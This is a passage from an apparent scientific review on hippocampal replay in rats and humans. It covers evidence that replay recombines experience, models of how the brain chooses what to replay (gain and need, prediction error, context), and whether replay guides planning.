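The exponent α describes how distance from the starting point grows with time. It is 1 for a path that continues straight ahead at constant speed and 0.5 for Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle in a fluid, which takes four times as long to get twice as far on average. The replays had exponents close to 0.5. The rats' own movements did not fit Brownian motion, and where the replays began was unrelated to where the rats had spent their time.

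These replays therefore did not copy the rats' runs, but they may still have contained only familiar steps. A rat that criss-crosses a small arena makes short steps between most neighbouring places, and a random process could combine those steps in many new orders. In ISTA's *Memories of movement are replayed randomly during sleep*, Stella suggests that experience probably limits what the brain can replay, but that the brain's circuits also have their own dynamics.

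The random walk may not describe all replay. Wu and Wei found steady drift in a considerable share of replay events on a straight track. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* reports that replays spread out faster during a spatial memory task than during the same animals' sleep afterwards, so the animal's state matters as well as its task. The paper also reproduces the range from random to more directed movement in a simulated network by changing only how much a neuron's recent firing reduces its further firing.

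### Dangers, barriers and goals

Wu and colleagues (2017) gave rats mild shocks in one zone of a track (*Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*). When the rats returned to the track, they avoided the zone, yet replays ran from where they stood into it. The rats had walked that path before the shocks, so it was familiar. They did not then follow the replayed path, so replay does not simply trace the next movement in advance.

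In 2022, Widloski and Foster moved the barriers and goals in a rat's arena between sessions to test whether replay adapts to a changing environment. The replays followed new routes to the goals and mostly went around the barriers, although the place fields did not rearrange wholesale. A fixed set of stored paths could not explain this. But the rats moved around in each new layout, so they could have learned which places were still connected.

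The Honeycomb maze, made of platforms that rise and sink, separates the direction of the goal from the direction in which a rat moves. The rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring ones rise, then chooses between them. It repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal, often by an indirect route. Yu, Ji and colleagues analysed 137,651 theta sweeps from five rats on this maze (*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, 2026). The sweeps tended to point towards the remembered goal, even when the rat was facing or moving another way.

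They also found 537 replay events that occurred when the rats were still and at least 50 centimetres from the goal. These also pointed towards the goal, and their direction was unrelated to the direction of the rat's head. The rats' movements had not favoured the goal direction, so the replays were not copies of recent runs. Yu and colleagues propose that replay draws on the earlier sweeps. Each sweep activates cells with neighbouring fields in quick succession, which could strengthen the links between them, and replay could then join several sweeps into one longer path. If they are right, replay can follow a path the rat has never taken, even though earlier sweeps have already activated the place cells along each part of it.

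Some patterns in replay may simply reflect neuronal fatigue. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for about three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just travelled. They reproduced this in a simulated network whose neurons became harder to activate after firing. Such fatigue would produce replays that look like a survey of alternatives, even without any comparison of options. But fatigue that lasts a few seconds cannot explain why Gupta's rats replayed a loop they had last run in an earlier session.

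### Chaining steps and composing maps

Chaining is the simpler account of how the brain could generate these paths. When a rat walks from one place to the next, cells with neighbouring fields fire together and the links between them strengthen. At rest, activity spreads along the strongest links. Gao (2023), in *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, gives a rule for this. If cells *i* and *j* fire at rates rᵢ and rⱼ, each moment of exploration changes the strength Jᵢⱼ of the link between them by

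Jᵢⱼ ← Jᵢⱼ + α(rᵢrⱼ − Jᵢⱼ),

where α is a learning rate. With enough exploration, the strength approaches the average of rᵢrⱼ, so it is high for cells that often fire together.

The rule explains how replay could go around a wall. Two places on either side of a thin wall are close in a straight line but far apart by walking distance. In Gao's model, a cell's firing falls off with walking distance, so cells on opposite sides rarely fire together, their link stays weak, and activity goes around the wall. In older models that set the links by straight-line distance, activity passes through it. When the layout changes, Gao's virtual rat updates its links, and its replays change with them. However, Gao builds walking distance into the cells' firing from the start, so the simulation shows how links could make replay follow a layout, but not how the cells come to reflect a new wall.

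*Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* adds a goal to a similar network. Its simulated prefrontal cortex stores the reward's location and biases hippocampal activity, which then moves across the map towards the goal along paths that do not copy earlier ones.

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the brain assembles a map from reusable parts. These include cells that fire when a wall, an object or a reward lies at a certain distance and direction. The hippocampus combines them with a code for position, so a cell there might fire only when the rat is at a particular spot and a reward is three steps to the north. Because the parts work in any environment, an animal in a new room only needs to work out how they fit together.

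In the six-square maze, an agent that finds food at C could record its location, then work outward, calculating the direction to the food from other squares without walking to them. From F the food is one square up, and from E it is one square up and one to the right. At B, "food one square to the right" would send the agent into the wall, so the map also needs the positions of walls. Bakermans and colleagues suggest that replay works outward in this way, carrying information about a newly found reward or wall to distant places and storing it there. In their account, replay helps build the map, whereas in the chaining account it mainly uses one.

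They compared two kinds of simulated agent. One received its absolute location, and the other received the distances and directions of walls and rewards. Both learned to choose good moves in the environment where they trained, but only the second chose well in a new one. The comparison shows how useful such a code would be, but it doesn't show that an animal can obtain one, because the researchers trained both agents on the correct moves and gave the second an accurate description of the layout.

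The animal evidence comes from two sets of hippocampal recordings. After replays that started from a newly discovered landmark, cells developed new firing fields at the distant places those replays had covered. When the landmark moved, a new field appeared at the same distance and direction from the landmark's new position. Composition predicts this result, which is hard to explain by links between places alone. But discovering the landmark could cause both the replay and the new field, so the order of events does not establish that replay created the field.

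The two accounts differ most clearly just after the environment changes. Suppose a rat watches a barrier move but has not yet walked around it. Replays that depend on links learned by walking should still follow the old layout, whereas replays drawn from a composed map could follow the new one at once. The baited-arm experiment comes closest to this test, but it involved a reward rather than a barrier, and its effect was small.

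### How the entorhinal cortex may keep paths plausible

To be useful, a simulated path has to move between neighbouring positions and should not pass through walls. The entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with much of the rest of the cortex, may help with both. Its grid cells each fire at many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. As an animal moves, activity among these cells shifts in a way that stays consistent across environments. If the same mechanism drives place cells during replay, a small shift in grid-cell activity would activate place cells for a neighbouring location rather than a random one. Cells that signal the distance and direction of walls could keep the path from crossing them, which the grid pattern alone would not do.

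Most of the evidence that replay simulates paths the animal has never taken is indirect. Yu and colleagues modeled a circuit in which direction cells receive a signal pointing to the goal and pass it through grid cells to place cells. Their simulation reproduced the goal-directed theta sweeps, and without the goal signal its sweeps alternated between left and right, as real sweeps do when rats forage. But the simulation did not include separate grid cells and instead included their effect in the connection from direction cells to place cells. It also modeled sweeps in a moving animal, whereas replay occurs in a different brain state.

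In 2017, Yamamoto and Tonegawa suppressed the input from one layer of the medial entorhinal cortex to the hippocampus in mice. This shortened the distances that replays covered while the mice were awake and resting, but not during slow-wave sleep. Entorhinal input therefore helps to sustain long replays in awake animals, but shorter replays are not necessarily less plausible. A test of plausibility would have to compare how often replays jump or cross walls with and without the input.

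The difference between waking and sleep also affects how to interpret the other experiments. Gupta's rats were awake in the maze, and Stella and colleagues point out that sensory signals through the entorhinal cortex could have helped drive the rats' replays. Stella's rats rested in a different box, so their surroundings could not have supplied the replayed paths.

### What decoding can establish

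Researchers have no independent record of what a replay event represents. While a rat is running, they can check its decoded position against camera footage, but while it is resting, they have nothing to check the decoded path against. They can only compare the replay with scrambled data, and the result depends on what they scramble.

Stella and colleagues looked for preplay of an arena that their rats had not yet entered. They compared the distances between successive decoded positions in the real data with those in two kinds of scrambled data. The real data differed clearly from data in which the cells' place fields were rotated at random, but not from data in which the spike times were shifted within each event. The rotation test alone could have led them to report preplay. Together, the results suggest that some cells already tended to fire together, but not yet in an order that formed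 a path.

New paths also create more opportunities for false matches. If a random event has a 5% chance of matching any one path, comparing it with four independent paths raises the chance of at least one match to 19%. This is the selection effect again, except that here researchers are choosing among candidate paths. Scrambled data can correct for it if the scrambled events get the same number of chances to match, but the correction applies to the total number of matches, not to single events. In the baited-arm experiment, chance would have produced about 79 of the 120 matches, but no one can tell which ones.

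Wu and Wei estimate that about 45% of ripples in awake animals have substantial sequential structure, compared with about 15% in the sleep that follows a task. Conclusions about replayed paths therefore describe a selected minority of ripples. The rest may represent single locations, other environments, or nothing that a spatial decoder can recognise.

This question is harder to answer in people because most studies cannot record single neurons. Researchers can instead use magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They train a program to recognise the brain's response to each of several pictures, then test whether signs of one picture tend to follow signs of another at a fixed delay while the person rests. This measures an average tendency over minutes of recording rather than identifying individual replay events. In *Human Replay Spontaneously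 Reorganizes Experience* (Liu et al., 2019), participants learned a rule for reordering pictures and then saw new pictures in a scrambled order. At rest, the decoded sequences followed the order that the rule implied, even though the participants had never seen the pictures in that order.

Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Replay Detection by TDLM in Post-Encoding Resting State*, found no replay at rest with the same type of analysis. To test whether they could have detected it, they inserted artificial sequences into a recording made before the participants had learned anything. They detected the sequences only when these occurred more than about once a second, so their failure to find replay is weak evidence that none took place. Positive results from similar recordings are also open to question, because they would require either very frequent replay or a more sensitive analysis.

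### Memory, model or both

A memory can also be a model. Dyna-Q's table is both, since it uses a record of earlier moves and their results to predict what a move will do. An agent that could only play back whole episodes would have a memory but not a model in this sense.

Replay recombines past experience as well as repeating it. The evidence for this comes from different tasks and laboratories, and includes the shortcuts, the random walks and the routes around moved barriers. There is much less evidence that replay extends to places an animal has never entered, and it comes mainly from the baited-arm experiment. Replay is best described as sampling from the animal's learned map, where some samples repeat a remembered path and others do not. However, a map of places is only part of a world model in the reinforcement learning sense.

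If replay mostly reuses steps the animal has taken, it should seldom simulate impossible ones, which would limit one source of model error. This is an inference, because none of these experiments was designed to measure such errors. It could fail where steps can't be reversed. Half of Gupta's shortcut ran against the direction the rats had travelled, and the same replay would have been wrong in a maze with one-way doors.

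To show that an animal is planning, an experiment has to connect replay with what the animal chooses next. Showing that the replayed path is new is not enough. Stella's rats produced new paths in their sleep, when they had no goal to reach and no choice to make. A rat planning a trip along a familiar route would replay an old path, as the rats near the shock zone may have done when they turned away.

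## How does the brain choose what to replay?

An animal at rest has time to replay only a small part of what it knows, and many replays would not change its behaviour. Suppose an agent in the six-square maze has tried every move and has just reached the food for the first time, so only moving up from F has a stored value above 0. It can replay any of 20 moves, four for each square except C, but only replaying the move right from E would improve its behaviour. Dyna-Q would need 20 random draws on average to find it.

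Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain replays whichever step would most increase the animal's expected reward. They showed that this increase is the product of gain and need. Gain is how much the replay would improve the animal's choice at the replayed state, and need is how often the animal expects to be there.

### Deriving the rule

Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, set out the derivation. Replaying a step updates the stored value of one action, and this may change the agent's policy from π_old to π_new. Let V_old(s) and V_new(s) be the values of the agent's present state s under the two policies, and Q_old and Q_new the corresponding values of actions. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The improvement therefore splits into two sums:

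V_new(s) − V_old(s) = Σₐ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] Q_new(s,a) + Σₐ π_old(a|s) [Q_new(s,a) − Q_old(s,a)].

The first sum is the effect of choosing differently now, and the second is the effect of choosing differently later. An action's value differs between the two policies only because the agent will behave differently in the states that follow. The difference is therefore γ times the expected change in value at the next state, which splits in the same way. Repeating the substitution gives

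V_new(s) − V_old(s) = Σₓ [Σᵢ γⁱ P(s→x, i, π_old)] × Σₐ [π_new(a|x) − π_old(a|x)] Q_new(x,a),

where P(s→x, i, π_old) is the probability that an agent following the old policy is in state x after i steps. If the replay changes the policy at only one state, s_k, the terms for all other states are zero. What remains is a product:

- **Need** = Σᵢ γⁱ P(s→s_k, i, π_old), the expected number of visits to s_k, with later visits counting for less.
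- **Gain** = Σₐ [π_new(a|s_k) − π_old(a|s_k)] Q_new(s_k,a), the advantage of the new choice over the old one, judged by the updated values.

The agent replays the step with the highest product, recalculates the products, and repeats until none exceeds a threshold. The threshold represents what the agent gives up by thinking instead of acting.

In the maze, all four actions at E start with a value of 0, so the agent picks each a quarter of the time. Replaying the move to the right raises its value to 0.9, and the agent then always picks it. The gain is 0.9 − 0.9/4, or about 0.68. A replay that doesn't change the policy has no gain, no matter how much it changes a stored value.

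### Reverse after a reward, forward before a run

Once the agent has replayed the move from E, moving right from D has a gain of 0.61. Once it has replayed that move too, moving down from A has a gain of 0.55. Prioritizing moves by gain therefore produces the backward order E, D, A, which spreads value most efficiently in Dyna.

Moving left from B then has a gain of 0.49, since it leads out of the dead end. But an agent starting at A now goes straight down to D and never enters B. The need of B is 0, so the agent does not replay the move.

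Before a run through a familiar maze, the gains are small. If they are also roughly equal, need determines the order of replay. For an agent waiting at A, the need is 1 for A, 0.9 for D, 0.81 for E and 0.73 for F, which produces forward replay. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* also summarises the theory in terms of gain, which favours states behind the agent after a surprise, and need, which favours those ahead. Diba and Buzsáki saw this pattern in rats. In their picture-ordering study, Liu and colleagues found that replay in people also reversed direction after a reward.

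The explanation of forward replay is less secure than that of reverse replay. When an agent has learned a maze perfectly, every gain is 0, so every product is also 0. Mattar and Daw's program avoided this by giving every step a small minimum gain, as Diekmann and Cheng point out in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*. The program added up these minimums along a sequence, so sequences scored higher just for being longer. When Diekmann and Cheng applied the minimum once per sequence instead, the model was less able to produce sequences during simulated sleep.

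### When the expected improvement is a mistake

The agent has to calculate gain from its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose a distant state has a need of 0.2. The action the agent currently picks there is worth 5, and replay would reveal another worth 8, so the gain is 3 and the priority, gain times need, is 0.6. A nearby state with a gain of 0.5 and a need of 0.9 has a priority of 0.45, so the agent replays the distant state first.

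Now suppose that the 8 is a model error and the action is really worth 2. The step's priority is still 0.6, because nothing in the calculation has changed. After the replay, the agent switches to the worse action and loses 3 at that state. Measured from where the agent is now, that is a loss of 0.6 instead of the 0.6 improvement the model predicted. With an accurate model, the step's gain would have been 0 and the nearby state would have come first.

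The same selection effect applies to replays as well as policies. For example, an agent might have ten states with equal need, each with one alternative action that is really worth the same as the agent's current choice. The model estimates the value of each alternative with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. On average, a state picked at random appears to offer a gain of 0.40 and the top-ranked state appears to offer 1.54, although the real gain is 0 in every case.

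Errors that make actions look worse lead to less replay. If the model underrates an action the agent was not going to choose anyway, the choice stays the same and the gain is 0. Underrating the preferred action can produce a gain because the agent may switch, but this case is less common, since each state usually has one preferred action and several others.

The formula suggests that ranking replays by expected improvement can favour model errors that make actions look better than they are, but researchers have not observed this in these experiments. Antonov and Dayan note that Mattar and Daw's theory assumes a fully known environment, in which there would be no such errors. If the agent has time to replay every useful step, it ends up with the policy that is best according to its model, whatever the order. When replay time is short, ranking by gain and need makes these errors affect the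 agent's behaviour sooner.

### Replay when the agent is uncertain

Antonov and Dayan extend the rule to an agent that knows it may be wrong about the world. Their simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The agent knows that one lever gives a reward 51% of the time. It is unsure how often the other does, and its average estimate is 50%.

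An agent that treats both numbers as certain should always pull the first lever. But pulling the second also provides information, which the agent can use on later pulls. Suppose it starts out considering every payoff rate for the uncertain lever equally likely, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. After one win it would expect the lever to pay two thirds of the time, and after one loss, one third. It can then stay with the uncertain lever after a win and return to the known one after a loss:

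- Always pulling the known lever is worth 0.51 × 10 = 5.10.
- Trying the uncertain lever once is worth 0.50 + 0.9 × (½ × 6.67 + ½ × 5.10) = 5.80.
- If the agent ignores what it could learn, the same trial seems to be worth only 0.50 + 0.9 × 5.10 = 5.09.

Antonov and Dayan include the value of information by replacing states with belief states, which combine the agent's situation with its beliefs about the world. Replay then updates the values of actions in belief states that the agent has only imagined, such as "I tried the uncertain lever and it gave a reward". In one simulation that looked three pulls ahead, the agent made five such updates before the expected benefit fell below its threshold. By then it valued the uncertain lever more highly than the known one.

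Need also has a different meaning in this bandit. Each pull of the uncertain lever changes the agent's belief, and the agent never returns to an earlier one, so need is the discounted chance of ever reaching a belief state rather than a count of repeated visits. It still depends on the current policy, which can hinder exploration. If the agent never expects to go somewhere, need there is 0 and the agent cannot use replay to discover a reason to go, as with square B in the maze. Antonov and Dayan avoid this by making the policy partly random, so every belief state has some need.

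The researchers then simulated a maze based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's work, with three corridors of different lengths leading to a reward. Barriers closed the shorter routes for the first 2,000 moves, and then the researchers removed one to open a shortcut. An agent that ranked replay by ordinary gain and need kept using the longest corridor for another 2,000 moves. Its replay relied on a model that still included the barrier, so it reinforced the old route.

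By contrast, when an agent was unsure whether the way past the barrier was open, its replays began at the barrier and worked back to where it stood, spreading the value of finding out. It then went to look. A simpler method, which Sutton proposed for Dyna, adds a bonus to actions that the agent has not tried for a long time. Antonov and Dayan object that every neglected action eventually gets this bonus, whether or not trying it would provide useful information.

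The simulation also showed a weakness in replaying one step at a time. When the agent found that the barrier was still in place, it lowered the value of crossing it, but nearby squares kept the high values that earlier replays had given them. Lowering any one of those values did not improve the next choice enough to justify a replay, so the agent kept visiting squares that no longer led anywhere useful. Antonov and Dayan solved this by calculating the benefit of updating a whole sequence at once, which allowed the agent to lower the values all the way back to the start.

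Their agent gives uncertain actions extra value when the information could be useful, whereas some artificial agents avoid model errors by penalising uncertain predictions. Either approach can make sense, depending on whether the agent can test its predictions in the real environment. An animal that overestimates a shortcut wastes a trip but learns from it, while an agent that trains only inside its model can't correct the estimate because it never tries the real shortcut.

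### Ranking by surprise

In machine learning, a simpler way to choose what to replay is to rank steps by prediction error, the difference between a stored value and its updated estimate. *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics* credits the idea to Moore and Atkeson, Peng and Williams, and later Schaul and colleagues.

The earlier version, prioritized sweeping, works with a learned model. When the value of a state changes, the algorithm finds the moves that lead into that state and calculates how much each move's value would change. It puts these moves in a queue, updates the one with the largest change, and repeats the process from there. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* explains that a surprise in one place may alter the value of the states and actions that could have led there. Good and bad surprises both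 count because both show that a value needs correcting.

In the maze, prioritized sweeping also works backwards from the food, but less selectively than gain does. After the first success, three moves have a prediction error of 0.9. One is the useful move right from E. The other two are moves from F into its outer walls, which leave the agent in F, one move from the food. Updating those two makes the stored values more accurate but has no gain, because the agent would still move up from F.

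Schaul and colleagues' method, prioritized experience replay, uses recorded transitions instead of a model. It picks transition i with a probability proportional to |δᵢ|^α, where δᵢ is the prediction error at the transition's last update and α sets how strongly the size of that error affects the choice. With α = 0, every transition is equally likely. The algorithm makes smaller updates for transitions it picks more often, so that those with large errors don't have too much influence on what the agent learns. Replay can't invent a transition because each one was recorded, but the agent still uses its own estimates to value the state that followed.

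Ranking by surprise can still favor overestimates. Suppose the agent in the earlier example had stored a value of 4 for the action that the model wrongly puts at 8. The prediction error would be 4, whereas an accurate estimate of 2 would give an error of only 2, so the model's mistake raises the step's priority. Ranking by surprise is more useful after a disappointment, because a large fall in value ranks as high as a large rise. Prioritized sweeping can therefore pass the lower value back to earlier steps even when the agent's next choice would stay the same.

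### Prediction errors in rats

In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, Roscow and colleagues designed a task to separate reward from surprise. Six rats searched for sugar water on a maze with three arms, which gave a reward on 75%, 50% and 25% of valid visits. A rat that went straight back into the same arm got no reward. After 15 daily sessions, the researchers changed the best and worst arms to 87.5% and 12.5%, and for the last two sessions they swapped these two probabilities. An experienced rat should be more surprised by a reward on an arm that rarely gives one than by the same reward on an arm that often does.

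The better of the two error-biased versions of their Q-learning model always replayed the type of trial with the largest recent prediction error. It beat a model without replay even when it replayed only one trial between sessions. The other version, which picked trials in proportion to their errors, also predicted better on average than the model without replay, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both versions had one more adjustable parameter than the models with random or reward-biased replay, and an extra parameter can improve a fit by itself. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the trials, no form of replay improved the predictions, which suggests that the advantage came from how the rats learned over time.

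The researchers then recorded activity in the hippocampus and ventral striatum of three other rats. The ventral striatum is involved in learning from reward. They looked for pairs of cells that fired together during the task and again during ripples while the rats rested afterwards.

Pairs of one hippocampal and one striatal cell became more active together as the rat approached a reward site, and more so on the arm where it had most reason to expect a reward, so their activity reflected expected reward. Pairs within the striatum fired together more after a reward on the 50% arm than on the 87.5% arm, so their activity reflected surprise. These results only partly support the model, and Roscow and colleagues say that the recordings do not directly test the competing rules.

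They also did not compare prediction error with gain and need, though their task suggests a way to do so. On an arm that gives a reward half the time, a rat that knows the odds perfectly still makes a prediction error of 0.5 on every visit, leaving aside discounting. On the 87.5% arm, its average error is about 0.22. A rule that chose replays by the size of the error would keep favouring the 50% arm after the rat had nothing left to learn there, whereas gain would fall to 0 on both arms.

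Earlier evidence that reward increases replay is often ambiguous in the same way, because a new or larger reward is also a surprise. One experiment on a straight track helps separate the two explanations. When researchers raised the reward at one end, rats replayed more there, which fits either explanation. When they removed the reward, replay decreased, although the missing reward should have been a large surprise. Roscow and colleagues acknowledge that this fits reward better than surprise, and suggest that good surprises may affect replay more than bad ones. Gain is similarly asymmetric, since a better reward usually gives the agent more reason to change its policy than a worse one does.

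### Two accounts without a calculation of gain

Gain is hard to calculate in a brain. To rank its memories, an animal would have to try out an update for each one, note how much its behaviour would improve, and then undo the change. Diekmann and Cheng argue that this is unlikely, because the same neural activity that tests an update would also alter the connections between the cells. They give each stored experience e a priority that depends on the experience just replayed, eₜ:

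R(e|eₜ) = C(e) × D(e|eₜ) × [1 − I(e)].

C is the strength of the experience, which increases each time the animal has it, and further with reward. D is its similarity to eₜ, based on how close the two places are by a path around any walls. I is inhibition, which jumps to 1 after a replay and then fades, keeping replay from returning immediately to the same place. For example, an experience with strength 10, similarity 0.5 and inhibition 0.9 scores 0.5. A weaker one with strength 4, the same similarity and no inhibition scores 2, so replay is more likely to move on to it.

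Simulated agents using this rule learned almost as fast as agents using Mattar and Daw's on a straight track, in an open field and in a labyrinth, but only in a "reverse" mode, which favors experiences that end where the last one began. In a "default" mode, which compares starting points, they learned only slightly faster than with random replay, but it was this mode that produced shortcuts like those in Gupta's rats and forward replay at the start of a trial. Diekmann and Cheng therefore propose that the brain switches between modes, using the reverse mode more often after large prediction errors. Their rule avoids calculating gain, but the switch still depends on how wrong the animal's value estimates have been.

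Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro go further in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* by explaining replay without values. Their model comes from research on how people recall lists. During experience, the brain links each place to a context, which is a running average of experience weighted toward the most recent. Rewarding or new places form stronger links. At rest, one place becomes active and brings back its context, which activates another place that shares part of it. The cycle repeats until it stops by chance or reaches something unrelated to the task.

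The direction of replay then depends on where it begins. When a rat is waiting at the start of a track, cues around it activate the first place, whose only neighbours in memory are the places that came next, so replay runs forwards. When the rat is at the food, the cues activate the last place, and replay can only run backwards. The model produces the same change of direction as one based on gain and need, but without estimating future reward. It also makes replay less likely to start from places that were very active in recent experience, so weaker memories are more likely to be replayed.

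Which account is right affects how easily errors in an animal's model could mislead it. If replay depends on gain, overrating a step can raise its priority for replay. In the two memory-based accounts, a false prediction of improvement does not raise a step's priority. Diekmann and Cheng's rule also favours frequent experiences, where a learned model should be most accurate. It might therefore limit model exploitation, though this is an inference and they did not propose the rule for that purpose. The protection would also be incomplete, because reward strengthens an experience too, and a place that once held food may stay prominent in replay after the food has gone.

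### Which findings separate the accounts?

Several well-known results, including the one from the baited-arm experiment, fit all three accounts. Antonov and Dayan reproduced that result with an agent whose model allowed for the see-through barrier opening. Diekmann and Cheng treated the rats' attention to the arm as a weak form of experience. Zhou and colleagues gave their model both arms as learned sequences and strengthened the rewarded one. The table compares this result with three others.

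| Finding | Gain and need | Context and memory | Strength, similarity and inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward replay before a run, reverse replay after it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay of the baited arm | If the agent is uncertain about the barrier | If seeing the arm counts as experience | If seeing the arm counts as experience |
| Less reverse replay after a reward shrinks | Yes | Yes | No |
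| More replay of places not recently visited | If the agent forgets | Yes | No |

The last finding also has a parallel in people. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023), participants who had just received feedback replayed paths they had visited less recently.

Changes in replay during learning are more direct evidence against the gain-and-need theory. As an animal masters a task, surprises become rare and gains shrink, so the theory predicts that reverse replay will decline faster than forward replay. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats repeated one task over eight sessions. Replay became less frequent, but the share that ran backwards stayed about the same, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' model. They also point out that forward replay is more common in sleep than in waking rest, whereas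 Mattar and Daw's model predicts mostly reverse replay until behaviour has settled.

The goal's position may also matter. When the reward is at the end of a track, a rat resting there has only places behind it to replay. If the reward is partway along, the context account predicts a more even mix of directions, but gain should still spread backwards from the food. Zhou and colleagues find the more even mix in Gupta's figure-eight maze and a stronger reverse bias on a straight track, but these were separate experiments with different tasks, so the reward's position was not the only difference.

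None of this rules out a role for gain. Zhou and colleagues tried to match the general pattern of each result, not exact numbers. They also had to assume the mechanism that holds back recently active places, which makes replay less frequent with practice in their simulations. Both theories could be partly right, because they answer different questions. Mattar and Daw describe which replays would be most useful, while Zhou and colleagues describe a process that could generate replay. Zhou and colleagues allow that such a process might approximate the useful order.

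A more decisive experiment would put rats on a route with no choices and then change the reward at the end. Replay could not improve the policy, so gain would be 0 and the change should not affect how much the rats replay. If reward works by strengthening memory, a larger reward should still produce more replay. The context account also predicts a similar effect from a striking event without reward.

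## Does replay guide the next choice or train later ones?

An animal could use replay to make its next choice or to change how it chooses later on, and which it does affects how long an error in its model does harm. In the six-square maze, suppose an agent's model is missing the wall between B and C. If the agent plans at the moment of choice, it walks from A to B, pushes against the wall once, corrects its model and plans a new route through D.

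An agent that has already trained on the faulty model has stored a value of 1 for moving right from B. With a learning rate of 1, the first failed push lowers that value only to 0.9, because the agent is still in a square it rates highly. Without further simulation, it pushes against B's three walls at least four times before it rates returning to A as highly as pushing again. Once back at A, it follows the values stored there and moves to B again.

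The timing of a replay doesn't establish whether it guides the next choice or trains later ones. In Mattar and Daw's theory, which ranks replays by gain and need, an animal about to run may replay the path ahead, but each replay also changes a stored value. The animal can use that value seconds later and keep it for weeks. If a replay makes a lasting change, a mistake in the simulation can last too.

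### Evidence for planning

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. Rats in an open arena alternated between searching for food at unpredictable places and returning to a home well whose location they had learned. Before they set off for home, their replays tended to run from their current location to the home well, and the replayed paths resembled the routes they then took. But the rats' memory of the home well might have produced both the replays and the walks, without the replays affecting the walks.

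In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues suppressed ripples in rats running on a W-shaped maze. The rats had to return from an outer arm to the centre, then choose the outer arm they had not just visited. Without ripples, they got worse at choosing the outer arm but not at returning to the centre. This fits the idea that ripples support planning, since only the outward choice depended on where the rat had just been. But the rats were still learning the task, so they may have failed to store what they needed for later planning rather than failed to plan during the ripples, as Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues point out in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (2021).

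In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) show how replay could change a decision without changing any connections between neurons. They trained an artificial network to find a hidden reward in a 4-by-4 maze, with a new layout every 20 seconds of simulated time. At each step the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a sequence of up to eight moves, called a rollout, which took 120 milliseconds. It drew the imagined moves from its own policy and predicted their results with a learned world model. It then received as input the imagined moves and whether they had reached the predicted reward. Jensen and colleagues suggest that in the brain, the prefrontal cortex would act as the network and the hippocampus as the world model.

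After training, the researchers froze the network's connections, so a rollout could change only its ongoing activity. A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and one that missed the goal made that move less likely. The network found shorter routes when it was made to perform more rollouts, up to at least 15. Most of this benefit disappeared when the rollouts' results were withheld. The network's activity was reset for each new maze, so a misleading rollout could affect several choices in one maze but none in the next. Such an error can last longer than one that affects a single choice, but not as long as one stored in lasting values.

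Jensen and colleagues then reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings from rats in a maze with movable barriers. A rat's next move matched the first step of a replay more often when the replay had reached the home well without crossing a wall. When a rat replayed at least three paths during one pause, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal, as if each replay had improved the policy that produced the next. The increase was statistically significant from the first replay to the third, but not from the first to the second. Neither pattern appeared when the rats did not know where the reward was.

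Both patterns could arise without replay affecting behaviour. A rat that already knows the way may replay good routes and also take them. If rats tend to stop replaying after a successful replay, pauses with three or more replays will mostly be ones where the early replays failed, which would make the later ones look better by comparison. Jensen and colleagues think this is less likely because the rats had to wait several seconds for the next reward anyway, but they could not rule it out.

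In people, Wimmer and colleagues found a link between replay and the need to plan. Their participants moved between two environments. Each had two starting screens that led to the same two paths, and the reward at the end of each path drifted over time. If the starting screen was the same as on the last visit, participants could repeat a choice that had earned a high reward, but if it was different, they had to work out which option led to the better path.

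Before the choice, participants replayed the available paths more strongly when the starting screen had changed. Replay of paths in the other environment did not differ in this way. Because the researchers pooled the two available paths to increase statistical power, this result links the amount of replay to the demand for planning but does not show that what people replayed determined what they chose.

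### A task with eight arms

Gillespie and colleagues designed a task to separate a rat's next choice from its history of rewards. Four trained rats ran a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. On each trial, a rat had to keep its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds before it could choose an arm, which left time for planning. After 4 to 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without warning and the rat had to search for it.

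Before choosing, the rats most consistently replayed the arm that had held the reward in the previous round. During the search, this arm made up about 20% of the replays that represented an arm, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The rats replayed the arm they were about to choose only slightly more often than chance, and not every rat did so. They replayed the arm they had just visited less often than chance.

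Individual trials gave no better support for planning. On average, the rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial, so many choices followed no such replay. They replayed the correct arm no less often before errors than before correct choices. A rat was neither more nor less likely to go to the old goal after replaying it. A statistical model given the number of replays of each type of arm predicted errors at or very close to chance.

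The rats began to replay the current goal more, but did so consistently only after receiving at least five rewards there. Gillespie and colleagues therefore offer another reading of Pfeiffer and Foster's result. The rats may have replayed the home well because it was their next destination or because they had found food there many times.

The eight-arm task may not have needed much planning, though. A rat only had to remember which arm had last given a reward, and all the arms opened off the same central area. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena and in the barrier maze, rats had to find their way home from changing starting points. Replay could help with those choices even if it didn't help Gillespie's rats choose an arm.

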